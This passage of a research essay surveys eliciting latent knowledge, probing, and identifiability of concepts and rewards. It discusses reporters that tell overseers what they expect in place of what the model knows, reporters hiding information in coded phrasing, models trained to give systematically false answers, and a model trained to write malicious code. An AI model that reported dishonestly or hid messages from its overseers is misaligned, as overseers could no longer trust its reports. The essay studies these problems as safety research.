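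Better-informed labellers change which cases fall in the last row, but some cases remain there. For example, a person who planned the tampering could label it correctly even if it would fool an onlooker. But a simulator of an unusually careful person, one who checked for every trick a human could think of, would get those labels right too. People might use AI assistants to learn more science and label harder cases. Training a network may still be a more efficient way to acquire some kinds of knowledge than anything resembling science, in which case the predictor would still know things the labellers don't. In the worst case that Christiano and colleagues consider, people adopt the predictor's own world model and find that it has no variable for "diamond" or "robber". They would then still face ontology identification.

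Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a version of the argument. They call an answer truthful if it matches the facts and honest if it is the one the agent itself thinks most probable. In symbols, the answer y to a question about a variable Y is honest if

P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = y′ | o) for every other possible answer y′,

where P is the agent's own probability and o is what it observes. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. If a training method has no preference among agents that perform equally well on the training data, it may produce one that reports the evaluator's opinion instead of its own. If the evaluator does make mistakes during training, and the mistakes follow a pattern that an agent can learn, every agent that is optimal under all conditions will report the evaluator's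 opinion. This second result is less surprising than it sounds, since the training rewards agreement with the evaluator.

The theorem proves that dishonesty is possible but doesn't establish how likely it is. It covers only methods that judge an agent by its behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods that inspect the agent's internals. It also assumes that the agent and its developers use the same variables. The difficulty therefore remains even when they share an ontology, because a shared variable for "diamond in the room" doesn't ensure that the reporter uses that variable to answer.

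### Two proposed fixes

If behaviour cannot separate the reporters, designers can try to prefer one for how it works. An obvious candidate is a penalty on complexity, so that training minimises

(error on the labelled questions) + λ · (complexity of the reporter),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The errors are equal, so the simpler reporter wins. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person thinks, while the direct translator only needs definitions of the concepts in the question. This seems to favour the translator, especially if designers train a separate reporter for each question.

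In Christiano and colleagues' counterexample, the simulator's complexity depends only on the human model, so it stays fixed as AI systems grow. The translator's complexity depends on how much the predictor's concepts differ from ours. For example, a reporter that counts the people in a room needs a longer definition of "person" if the predictor represents molecules instead of solid objects, and the definition grows again with atoms and then fields. At some point it may become longer than a description of human reasoning, and the penalty would then select the simulator.

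The Alignment Research Center, which had published the original report, held a contest for solutions. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and gave 32 of them prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Many contestants suggested another fix, rewarding the reporter when its answers help a second AI with some other task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. The direct translator's answers carry information about events off camera, whereas the simulator's answers only repeat what the video already implies.

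The counterexample is a reporter that sends the information in code. It could encode what the second AI needs in its phrasing, or in its answers to questions that people cannot check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Designers can fix the phrasing and require the answers to be mutually consistent. The Alignment Research Center concedes that this could make the code much harder to compute, and that the counterexample then needs a further pessimistic assumption about the world. The center gave prizes to proposals that forced it to make such an assumption.

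The counterexamples show that neither fix is guaranteed to work, but not that either would fail on an actual network, because Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case that defeats it. They use this standard because a method that works on today's systems might stop working soon after AI surpasses people. In 2021 they hoped for significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards a clear account of why the problem is hard. In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues partly explained why it is hard but offered no solution.

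### Whether easy questions could identify every concept

The online essay on automated ontology identification, which raised the puzzle of where a system's understanding of values could come from, argues that a method that worked would accomplish something suspicious.

Let C be all the cases in which a question has a definite answer, and let E₀ be a smaller set of easy cases that people can answer perfectly. An automated identifier takes a predictor and the answers for E₀ and returns a reporter that never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and that answers "yes" to at least one case outside E₀. Developers can trust that new "yes", so they can add the case to E₀ to form E₁. They then train again to get E₂, and so on. Errors do not build up, because no reporter gives a false "yes". If developers can always find a predictor that supports another step, they can continue until they have settled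 every case in C.

In some of those cases, people would have to decide what their concept means. The essay's example is a surgical plan that would turn a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would work, but the dog would starve because its body couldn't digest any food on Earth. People would have to decide whether such a dog is healthy, and the person who labelled the easy cases may never have heard that molecules can be left- or right-handed. A mirror-image diamond, by contrast, would keep everything people want from a diamond. To handle both cases as people would wish, a reporter would need information about what people value in dogs and diamonds, but its training data consists of answers to plain factual questions. The essay concludes, by informal argument rather than proof, that a finite set of easy answers cannot be enough.

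The essay acknowledges that it has not shown that the process converges on the full set. Adding a case at every step does not guarantee covering all of them, just as repeatedly halving the distance to a boundary never reaches it. A reader found a deeper problem in the assumption that a suitable predictor exists for every easy set on the way to C. The more disputed cases C contains, the less believable this assumption becomes. On this reading, the information about values comes from the assumption itself.

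The essay's requirement that the reporter be a simple function of the predictor's internal state might supply the missing information. A preference for simple functions picks out one way of extending a concept beyond its examples, though not necessarily the way people would choose. No dog in the training data is a mirror image, so the simplest rule for "healthy" might ignore handedness, as it ignores which way the dog is facing. It would work better if the predictor already had a variable for whether an animal can live on the food around it, and if "healthy" were a short function of that variable. Simplicity therefore helps to the extent that the AI's concepts already follow the distinctions people care about, and whether they do is an empirical question about trained networks.

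The other reply is that the reporter could answer "ambiguous" whenever a concept stops applying clearly, and a planner could then look for a plan under which the diamond is unambiguously safe. The essay argues that knowing when to answer "ambiguous" already requires knowledge of values, since the mirror-image dog is a borderline case only because people care whether dogs can eat. This is a good objection to a method that has to recognise every borderline case. It has less force against the original proposal, because Christiano and colleagues restrict themselves to questions with clear answers. For example, a stolen diamond is gone under anyone's definition, even if nobody can see that it is.

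The dog case is also less mysterious if people ask more questions. An honest reporter could answer "Will it be able to eat?" because the question is factual. But people would have to know that the question was worth asking, and that is knowledge about their values. A successful reporter would make it much easier to specify Z, but people would still have to work out which parts of Z should enter U.

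### Probing for what a model knows

Researchers test how often real networks contain a usable counterpart of a human concept, which arguments about guarantees can't establish. They use *probes*, small classifiers that read a property from a network's activations (the numbers its layers compute). Most of this work concerns language models and a single concept, truth.

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues introduced a probe that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search. Each yes-or-no question appears twice, once with the answer "yes" (x⁺) and once with "no" (x⁻). The probe assigns each version a probability p of being true, and training minimises

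[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term favours confident answers, since otherwise the probe could assign 0.5 to everything. The method found directions in activation space that tracked the correct answers, without labels for which answers were correct. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) notes that most later studies agree that language models represent truth roughly linearly, and its own probes generalised reasonably well with limited supervision.

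This does not solve the vault problem, because the formula measures whether the probe's answers are consistent and confident, not whether they are true. A probe that reported what a typical person believes would also give opposite answers to x⁺ and x⁻ with full confidence, and would also score zero. The direct translator and the human simulator therefore get the same score again, even though the probe looks inside the network. A probe with "true" and "false" swapped would score zero too, so people have to supply at least the information about which answer means "true".

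To test whether a probe can contradict a model's output, researchers need a model that gives false answers while representing the true ones. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced models deliberately trained to make systematic errors when a certain cue appeared in the prompt. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), linear probes could recover the correct answer from these models' activations even when the output was wrong. A direct translator would have to do the same, but this experiment was an easier case. The researchers had created the gap between knowledge and output themselves, and they knew the right answers, whereas the predictor in the vault represents facts that nobody can label.

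Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, hid a fact more thoroughly. They trained a language model to describe a secret word without ever saying it, and the word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. To recover it from the model's internals, they used the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations directly into words, and sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many candidate features that may differ from one training run to the next. Both techniques recovered the word, but so did questioning the model from outside, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone needed to look inside. A single ordinary word is also about the easiest concept to recognise once found.

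A test in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (June 2025) separates having a concept from knowing that someone cares about it. The paper describes a method that trains a model on labels it generated itself, without human answers. To probe the method's limits, the researchers invented a person who likes poems about the sun. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, labelled that one as better, and asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to judge which was better. The method did no better than random guessing. The model can surely recognise the word "sun", so it had the relevant part of Z. It lacked the preference, which is part of U, and searching the model's knowledge could not produce it. This is a small practical counterpart of the argument about easy questions.

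*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (February 2026) is the most demanding of these tests. It covers methods that use no labels and methods trained on easy questions in the hope that they generalise to hard ones, and it applies both probing and prompting. Its datasets include features more prominent than truth, unbalanced training sets, and questions that a model lacks the knowledge to answer. The prominent features misled every method, and the unbalanced training sets harmed some. Combining several predictors helped with some of the misleading features but didn't remove the problem.

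The methods also often gave confident answers to normative questions when they should have held back. This matters for the proposal that a reporter should decline to answer ambiguous questions, because a planner that relies on the answer "ambiguous" needs the reporter to give it at the right moments. The researchers add that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, where there are no correct labels to compare against.

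More recent methods have the network do more of the translation. *Split Personality Training* trains a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows, whereas earlier projects trained a separate network to put activations into words. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) exposes a model to overseers of varying quality during training, then instructs it to act as if an ideal overseer were watching. The paper cites earlier findings that models can estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that hidden activations can predict whether a generated claim is true when the text is misleading. These findings make it likely that the model often has the relevant knowledge. But the method relies on the model generalising from real overseers to an ideal one, and Friedl and colleagues showed that training on behaviour alone can't guarantee how a model will generalise.

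### The part of a model that it can put into words

A probe checks whether a network contains something like a concept that people chose. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, instead looked for everything a language model was ready to output in words, without choosing the concepts first. They mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic.

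Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the words the model produces now or later. Let h_ℓ,t be the activations at layer ℓ and position t in the text, and let h_final,t′ be those at the last layer at the same position or a later one. For each layer, the researchers computed the average

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

over positions and over 1,000 prompts. Averaging removes what is peculiar to any single prompt and leaves the model's general readiness to use a word. Applying J_ℓ to a set of activations and then the model's own final step, which converts activations into words, produces a ranked list of words for that moment. The researchers call the activations that a few of these word directions can build (usually no more than 25 at once) the *J-space*.

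The lists often contain concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers asked the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones. In a model that developers had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". These examples are closer to what a reporter in the vault would need, because the words describe something the output leaves out.

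The J-space accounts for a small share of what the network represents, never more than 10 percent of the variation in activations at any layer. The researchers also measured single concepts by asking the model to talk about each one and subtracting the model's average activations for 100 other concepts. At the median, 6 to 7 percent of a concept's representation lay inside the J-space. These figures are shares of variance, not of computation, but Anthropic also says that most of what the model does, including speaking fluently, recalling simple facts and using correct grammar, does not involve the J-space.

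The small part of a concept's representation that lies inside the J-space has a large effect on what the model can report. In one experiment, researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then swapped its representation for that of another item before the model named it. When they swapped only the part inside the J-space, the new item reached the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials. Swapping the part outside, scaled to the same strength, did so in only 5 percent, and this smaller effect disappeared when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers. These interventions show that the model uses this representation when it reports, which an ordinary probe cannot show because it detects only a correlation between activations and a concept.

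This is good evidence that some human concepts have identifiable counterparts in a large network, but we can infer much less about the rest of what the network represents. The lens finds directions for single items in the model's vocabulary, so it would miss any concept without a word, whether or not people could learn to understand it. Much of what it misses may be grammar and bookkeeping, or other parts of the same familiar concepts, rather than alien concepts.

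Another of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments shows that a concept can shape what a network predicts without appearing among the words it is ready to output. The researchers gave the model a passage set in the past and asked it either to predict the next word or to say when the events took place. Its predictions kept to the past tense, so it was using the information. Yet "past" appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked about the time of the events. An overseer who searched the vault's predictor for "theft" with the lens and found nothing could not conclude that the diamond was safe.

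## What data can settle about concepts and about goals

Searching a trained network shows which concepts one training run produced, but not whether another network could predict the same data equally well with different concepts. A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the available kind would single out one answer. This test applies both to concepts and to goals that a machine learns from people's behaviour, so we can use it to compare the two problems.

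### Different concepts, same data

Suppose a room has two latent variables, temperature z₁ and brightness z₂, each expressed as a deviation from its average. They are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). Sensors produce readings x = g(z₁, z₂), and a learner sees only the readings. It could build its model from z₁ and z₂, or it could rotate them by 45 degrees and use

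w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

Each new variable has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, which for these normal variables means that they are independent. So w₁ and w₂ have the same joint distribution as z₁ and z₂. A model that uses w₁ and w₂ needs a different formula for the readings, one that first rotates the variables back, but it gives every possible reading the same probability as the original model.

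Suppose the objective is to maximise the first latent, and the AI can reach any state with z₁² + z₂² ≤ 4. With the original latents, it moves to (2, 0), which makes the room much warmer and leaves the light unchanged. With the rotated latents, it moves to w = (2, 0), or about (1.41, 1.41) in the original latents, which warms the room less but makes it much brighter. If the learner had rotated the latents by 180 degrees, the AI would pursue the same objective by making the room as cold as possible.

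*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the problem is general. For any two or more independent latents z whose joint distribution has a density, there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every component of f(z) depends on every component of z (∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for all i and j). The latents don't have to be normal, because one can convert each into a normal variable, rotate, and convert back. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) extends the result to any model in which the distribution of the latents doesn't depend on another observed variable.

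Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image data sets whose true factors they knew, using six methods meant to separate the factors. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. They don't conclude that the task is hopeless, because the theorem covers arbitrary worlds and a learner can succeed if its assumptions happen to be true of the real one.

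### Assumptions that make concepts identifiable

Nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA) studies how to recover independent latents from observations that mix them nonlinearly. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, add an *auxiliary variable*, such as the time of each observation. They train a classifier to distinguish real pairs of observation and time from pairs whose times have been shuffled. Suppose temperature varies most at certain hours and brightness on certain days. A mixture of the two follows neither pattern cleanly, so the classifier does best when it separates them. According to *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026), such results recover the latents only up to their order and a separate transformation of each one, and they guarantee success only as the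 amount of data grows without limit.

Causal representation learning tries to recover latent variables that influence one another, often using interventions. A *perfect* intervention sets a variable regardless of its usual causes. For two latents, *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) proves that ordinary data plus one perfect intervention on each are enough to recover them, apart from some exceptional cases. With more latents, two different interventions on each are enough. Neither result requires knowing which variable an intervention changed.

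Interventions matter because a learner that only observes can fail to recover the causal variables. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) gives a counterexample, which can be illustrated with rainfall, s₁, and the level of a river, s₂ = h(s₁) + n₂, where n₂ covers everything other than rain. A flexible encoder can output s₁ and s₂ − h(s₁). These variables are independent and contain all the information in the originals, but the second is now only the part of the river level that rain doesn't explain. An AI told to keep that variable low would do nothing about a flood caused by rain. In the paper's experiments, training tended to find the real structure anyway, so the counterexample shows that this failure is possible but not that it is common.

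Real-world interventions are rarely perfect. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) allows more general differences between data sets and still recovers the whole causal graph, but it leaves some latent variables mixed with certain neighbours in the graph.

A result from May 2026 removes much of the ambiguity without labels or interventions. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, study a method that gives successive views of a scene similar representations while keeping the overall distribution of representations normal. They assume that the latents are normal and drift according to

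z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) · η,

where η is fresh noise and ρ lies between 0 and 1. A learned variable that is linear in the latents has a correlation of ρ between successive views. A quadratic one has ρ² and a cubic one ρ³, so with ρ = 0.9 the correlations are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Training therefore penalises every nonlinear distortion, and the best representation is Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection. What remains is exactly the ambiguity in the example of the room.

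Klindt and colleagues prove that a planner can work in the rotated variables without loss if its costs don't change under rotation. The distance from the average state is such a cost, but "maximise the first latent" is not. A target specified by example also works, because applying the rotation Q to both the state z and the goal g doesn't change the distance between them. People could therefore show such an AI a room they like, but couldn't tell it that the temperature matters and the brightness doesn't.

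*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, October 2026) removes the rotation by using the set of observations each latent affects, called its *dependency footprint*. Suppose temperature affects sensors 1 and 2, and brightness affects sensors 3 and 4, for a total of four links. After a 45-degree rotation, each variable affects all four sensors, for a total of eight. The method searches for the rotation with the fewest links. If no two latents have the same footprint and influences don't cancel exactly, the search recovers every latent up to order and sign, even when footprints overlap or one contains another.

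Zheng and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to slide a cup without moving a knife. If one learned variable mixes the two positions, a correction meant for the cup also moves the knife. In their experiments, the method recovered latents almost perfectly when their footprints differed. When two latents had identical footprints, it found the pair but couldn't separate them, as the theory predicts. All the tests used simulated or rendered scenes, and the algorithm minimised a smoother quantity instead of the count of links covered by the theorem. Zheng and colleagues suggest that identical footprints might not occur in the real world. This may be optimistic, because a scene's lighting and a camera's exposure setting can each affect every pixel.

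*DSReg* is one of several recent results that rely on structure instead of extra information. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) requires the sets of latents behind different observations to overlap in enough different ways to isolate each latent. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) compares classes of observations in which different concepts vary.

| Source | Added assumption | Ambiguity left over |
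|---|---|---|
| Hyvärinen and colleagues | An auxiliary variable changes the latents' distributions in enough ways | Order, and a separate transformation of each latent |
| *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* | Two different perfect interventions on each latent | Order, and a separate transformation of each latent |
| *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* | Varied environments, with noise that adds to each latent's causes | Order, and mixing with certain neighbours |
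| *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* | Sufficiently diverse classes of observations | Order, and a separate transformation of each latent |
| *Diverse Dictionary Learning* | Sufficiently diverse overlaps | Order, and a separate transformation of each latent |
| Klindt and colleagues | Normal latents with steady drift | Rotation or reflection |
| Zheng and colleagues | Normal latents with steady drift, and distinct footprints | Order and sign |

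Theoretical results for language models are weaker. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) shows that a model's activations are a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of individual concepts if the possible next words are diverse enough and the preceding text almost completely determines the concepts. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) analyses next-word prediction in a similar way, and *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) derives a linear relation for networks that learn to classify labelled data. If these conditions hold, they would help explain why simple linear probes work so often. But the mixture itself remains unknown, so finding a concept with a probe requires labels.

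Sparse autoencoders are designed to undo the mixture, on the assumption that few concepts are active at once. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) guarantees full recovery only when the true features are so rare that two are almost never active at once. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives conditions under which two trained autoencoders learn nearly the same features, apart from order and sign. Such agreement would show that the method is stable, but not that people care about the features it finds.

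No method can recover a latent variable that leaves no trace in the observations, such as whether the diamond in the vault is a perfect fake. Even when a method recovers the variables, unlabelled data alone cannot identify which one is temperature or which end of its scale is hot. Once the variables are separated, a few labels can be enough to identify both.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

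Researchers who study how to learn goals usually represent an objective as a *reward function* R(s, a, s′), which scores each step from a state s, through an action a, to the next state s′. The agent maximises the discounted total R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer R from observed behaviour.

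One source of ambiguity is *potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. Choose any bounded function Φ of the state, with Φ = 0 where an episode ends, and replace R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole episode, the added terms are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. No action can change it, so the same behaviour remains optimal.

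The new reward can still look very different. Suppose an agent can finish a task through the kitchen for a reward of 5 or through the hall for a reward of 4, and entering either room earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, the kitchen route is worth 0.9 · 5 = 4.5 and the hall route 3.6. If Φ is −100 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere, entering the kitchen scores −90 and finishing from it scores 105, so the kitchen route is still worth −90 + 0.9 · 105 = 4.5. Someone reading the new reward might nevertheless think the agent should avoid the kitchen.

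Recent work confirms that this ambiguity is a limit of the data, not of any one method. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that, with fixed dynamics and a standard model of a noisily rational expert, behaviour identifies the reward only up to a potential of this kind. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, where rewards for events of probability zero are also undetermined.

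Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, classify what several kinds of data leave undetermined, assuming an unlimited amount of each. *Redistribution* in the table means moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward.

| Data | What remains undetermined |
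|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| The choices of a noisily rational agent in every state | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Shaping with one potential for all starting states, and rewards for steps nobody can reach |
| Noise-free comparisons of fragments of episodes | Rewards for impossible steps and the overall scale, and in some environments much more |
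| Noisy comparisons of fragments of episodes | Only rewards for impossible steps |

It is odd that noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones. The reason is that Skalse and colleagues assume a particular kind of noise, in which people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. If the chance of preferring option B to option A is

exp(G_B) / (exp(G_A) + exp(G_B)),

where G is an option's total reward, then someone who picks B 73 percent of the time values it about 1 unit more than A, and someone who picks it 88 percent of the time values it about 2 units more. Someone who never makes mistakes picks B every time in both cases. The extra precision comes from knowing how people err, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people won't follow the formula exactly.

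Much of this ambiguity is harmless to an agent that acts in the environment where it learned. Potential shaping is also harmless elsewhere, since it preserves optimal behaviour under any dynamics. Redistribution is riskier. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability. Rewards of 4 for A and 0 for B average 2, as do rewards of −96 for A and 100 for B. If the agent moves to an environment where A occurs 90 percent of the time, the averages become 3.6 and −76.4. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards can depend on the next state, such data may place no constraint on an action's average reward when the dynamics change.

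Researchers can narrow the possibilities with further assumptions, as they do for concepts. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) notes that a constant reward fits any demonstration, and it looks for rewards that separate the demonstrators from a policy that people assume to be much worse. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prefers rewards that change rarely over time or combine a few shared features. This preference resembles the one for sparse footprints, but its justification is weaker. A physical object affects only part of a scene because of how the world works, but nothing comparable requires human preferences to be simple.

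All these results take the states as given, so they assume that someone has already specified the ontology correctly. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, warns that if the states leave something out, the learned reward can absorb beliefs and constraints. For example, a commuter may avoid the train because the station feels unsafe at night. A model with no variable for safety would attribute this to a dislike of trains, so an error in Z would appear as a preference in U. The model would keep predicting that dislike even after the station became safer.

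### Preferences and mistakes

People also choose badly in systematic ways. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward and p is a *planner*, a function that turns any reward into a policy (a rule for choosing actions). The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R) and has to infer both p and R from it.

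Without assumptions about the planner p, a person's policy π is compatible with every reward R, because for any R there is a planner that ignores its input and always returns π. The observer in this argument already knows the person's policy and environment perfectly, so watching for longer cannot help.

A natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and they identify three pairs that fit any behaviour and are about as simple as possible:

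- The person wants nothing, and the planner outputs π whatever the reward.
- The reward is 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The reward is −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

None of these needs much more than a description of π, and no pair can need much less, since every pair that fits can generate π. A realistic pair also has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. Suppose π takes a million bits, the extra instructions for a degenerate pair take 100, and the details of human bias take another 5,000. A prior that halves with each extra bit would favour the degenerate pair by a factor of 2^4,900. (The numbers are invented.)

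The claim that realistic pairs are more complex is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that judgements of what is rational differ between cultures, and even within one person over time. Someone could answer that goals and biases generate human behaviour, so describing them might be the shortest way to describe π. Even then, realistic pairs would only be as simple as the alternatives, so simplicity could not single them out.

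The result about reversed rewards doesn't depend on the conjecture. Define −p as the planner that flips the sign of any reward before applying p. Then −p applied to −R produces the same policy as p applied to R, and the reversed pair is almost exactly as simple. For example, if a chess player wants to win but plays badly and loses, the same moves fit a player who wants to lose but chooses moves as if trying to win. An AI that chose the reversed explanation would help the player lose.

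People immediately reject the reversed explanation, and they mostly agree in doing so. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, that they didn't learn from observation alone. They hope that a few such assumptions would let a machine learn the rest from data. If they're right, the theorem would be a smaller obstacle in practice than it sounds. But asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem, because an answer is also behaviour, and treating it as sincere requires an assumption about the planner. Studying the brain would rule out many planners, but someone would still have to decide which parts of its activity are goals and which are errors.

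### Objectives that leave something out

Suppose instead that people state part of the objective correctly and omit the rest. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a world by L attributes, all of which people care about. A robot receives a proxy objective that includes only J < L of them. Human utility U increases with every attribute, and the proxy increases with each attribute it includes. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0. Because C also increases with every attribute, raising one eventually requires lowering another. Each attribute k has a minimum value bₖ.

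If the robot settles in a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could have traded more of it for something in the proxy. Suppose that, for every level u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Then the main theorem shows that, for any u and any incomplete proxy, optimisation eventually brings utility down to u or below if some omitted attribute's lowest possible value is low enough. The converse also holds.

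For example, let a be a company's revenue and b its users' well-being, with total utility U = a + b and the constraint eᵃ + eᵇ ≤ 2. The world starts at a = b = 0. A robot that maximises only a can lower b to −1 and raise a to 0.49, or lower b to −5 and raise a to 0.69. It can never raise a above 0.693, but it always gains a little by lowering b further. At b = −100, U is about −99.3.

The conclusion assumes that the robot never stops optimising. It also assumes that the omitted attributes can fall far and that they compete with the proxy for resources. If either of these is false, the loss is limited. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can gain if they keep updating the proxy to include whatever matters most at the time. This works if the robot wastes nothing, moves slowly compared with the updates, and doesn't interfere with them.

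Their other remedy helps show whether the theorem describes a failure of ontology or of objective. If the robot holds every omitted attribute constant, any improvement in a suitable proxy is a real improvement. To do this, the robot needs variables for the omitted attributes, but it doesn't need to know how much people value them. If well-being is omitted, for example, the failure is one of ontology when the robot's world model has no variable for it, and one of objective when the variable exists but the designers left it out of the proxy. The theorem covers both cases because it depends only on which attributes the proxy includes, whether or not the robot represents the others.

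This is an argument for working on the ontology first, because a list of variables without any weights would prevent the worst outcome. But it has to be the right list. In the rotated model of the room, an AI that raised w₁ while holding w₂ constant would change temperature and brightness by equal amounts. An AI also can't hold everything constant, since any action moves air and uses energy. Somebody has to choose which attributes to protect, and that choice draws on human values even if it assigns no weights.

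### Grue and gavagai

Nelson Goodman described a related problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined an object as "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every green emerald seen before the date supports both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". "Grue" seems more complicated only to someone who starts with "green" and "blue". A speaker who started with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need to mention the date to define "green".

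Beyond the theorems, Goodman's example gives a reason to be careful with simplicity and sparsity, since both depend on the starting vocabulary. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their measure of simplicity varies with the programming language. Footprints in *DSReg* vary with how the sensors record the world. A small object affects few pixels, but it would affect almost every number if the camera stored each image as a set of spatial frequencies.

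W. V. Quine, in *Word and Object* (1960), imagined a linguist who hears a speaker say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "stage in the life of a rabbit". Quine argued that rival translations could fit everything speakers are disposed to say, because the linguist can adjust the translation of other words, such as those for counting, to compensate. The identifiability theorems assume that true latents exist and concern whether data reveal them, whereas Quine denied that there is always a correct translation to find.

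Rival translations become a practical problem when an AI translates a single word and optimises for what it refers to. Ten rabbits that each live for one year and one rabbit that lives for ten years add up to the same amount of rabbit life, but not the same number of rabbits. If the AI also translated the words for counting consistently, it would do what the speaker wanted under either reading. So Quine's argument threatens a complete translation of a language less than it threatens the plan of finding a few important concepts and building an objective from those alone.

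### What more data would remove

| Ambiguity | More observations of the same kind | Interventions or new environments | Labels or answers from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts: several latents mixed together | Only under assumptions such as distinct footprints | Yes, with enough interventions on each latent | Yes, for concepts that people can label |
| Concepts: which latent is which, and its sign | No | Only if people know what they changed | Yes, often with few labels |
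| Concepts: facts that leave no trace in the data | No | Only if the change exposes a trace | Only where people know the answer |
| Goals: potential shaping | No | Not if rewards can depend on the next state, but it does no harm to planning | Yes, from comparisons of fragments, if the model of human error is right |
| Goals: redistribution between outcomes | No | Yes, with enough variety in the dynamics | Yes, from comparisons of fragments, if the model of human error is right |
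| Goals: preferences or mistakes | No | No | Only with assumptions about how answers reflect preferences |

More data of the same kind removes little ambiguity about either concepts or goals. Experiments help more with concepts, because an engineer can turn up the heater and see which variable changes. Observing people in new environments also removes some ambiguity about rewards, but only if the observer already knows how people's choices relate to their goals. An engineer can check a temperature label with a thermometer, but no comparable instrument shows whether a choice was a preference or a mistake. Concepts have this advantage only when they have effects that can be measured. "Healthy" and "person" have disputed boundaries, and labels for them depend on human judgement much as answers about goals do.

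## Whether different minds arrive at the same concepts

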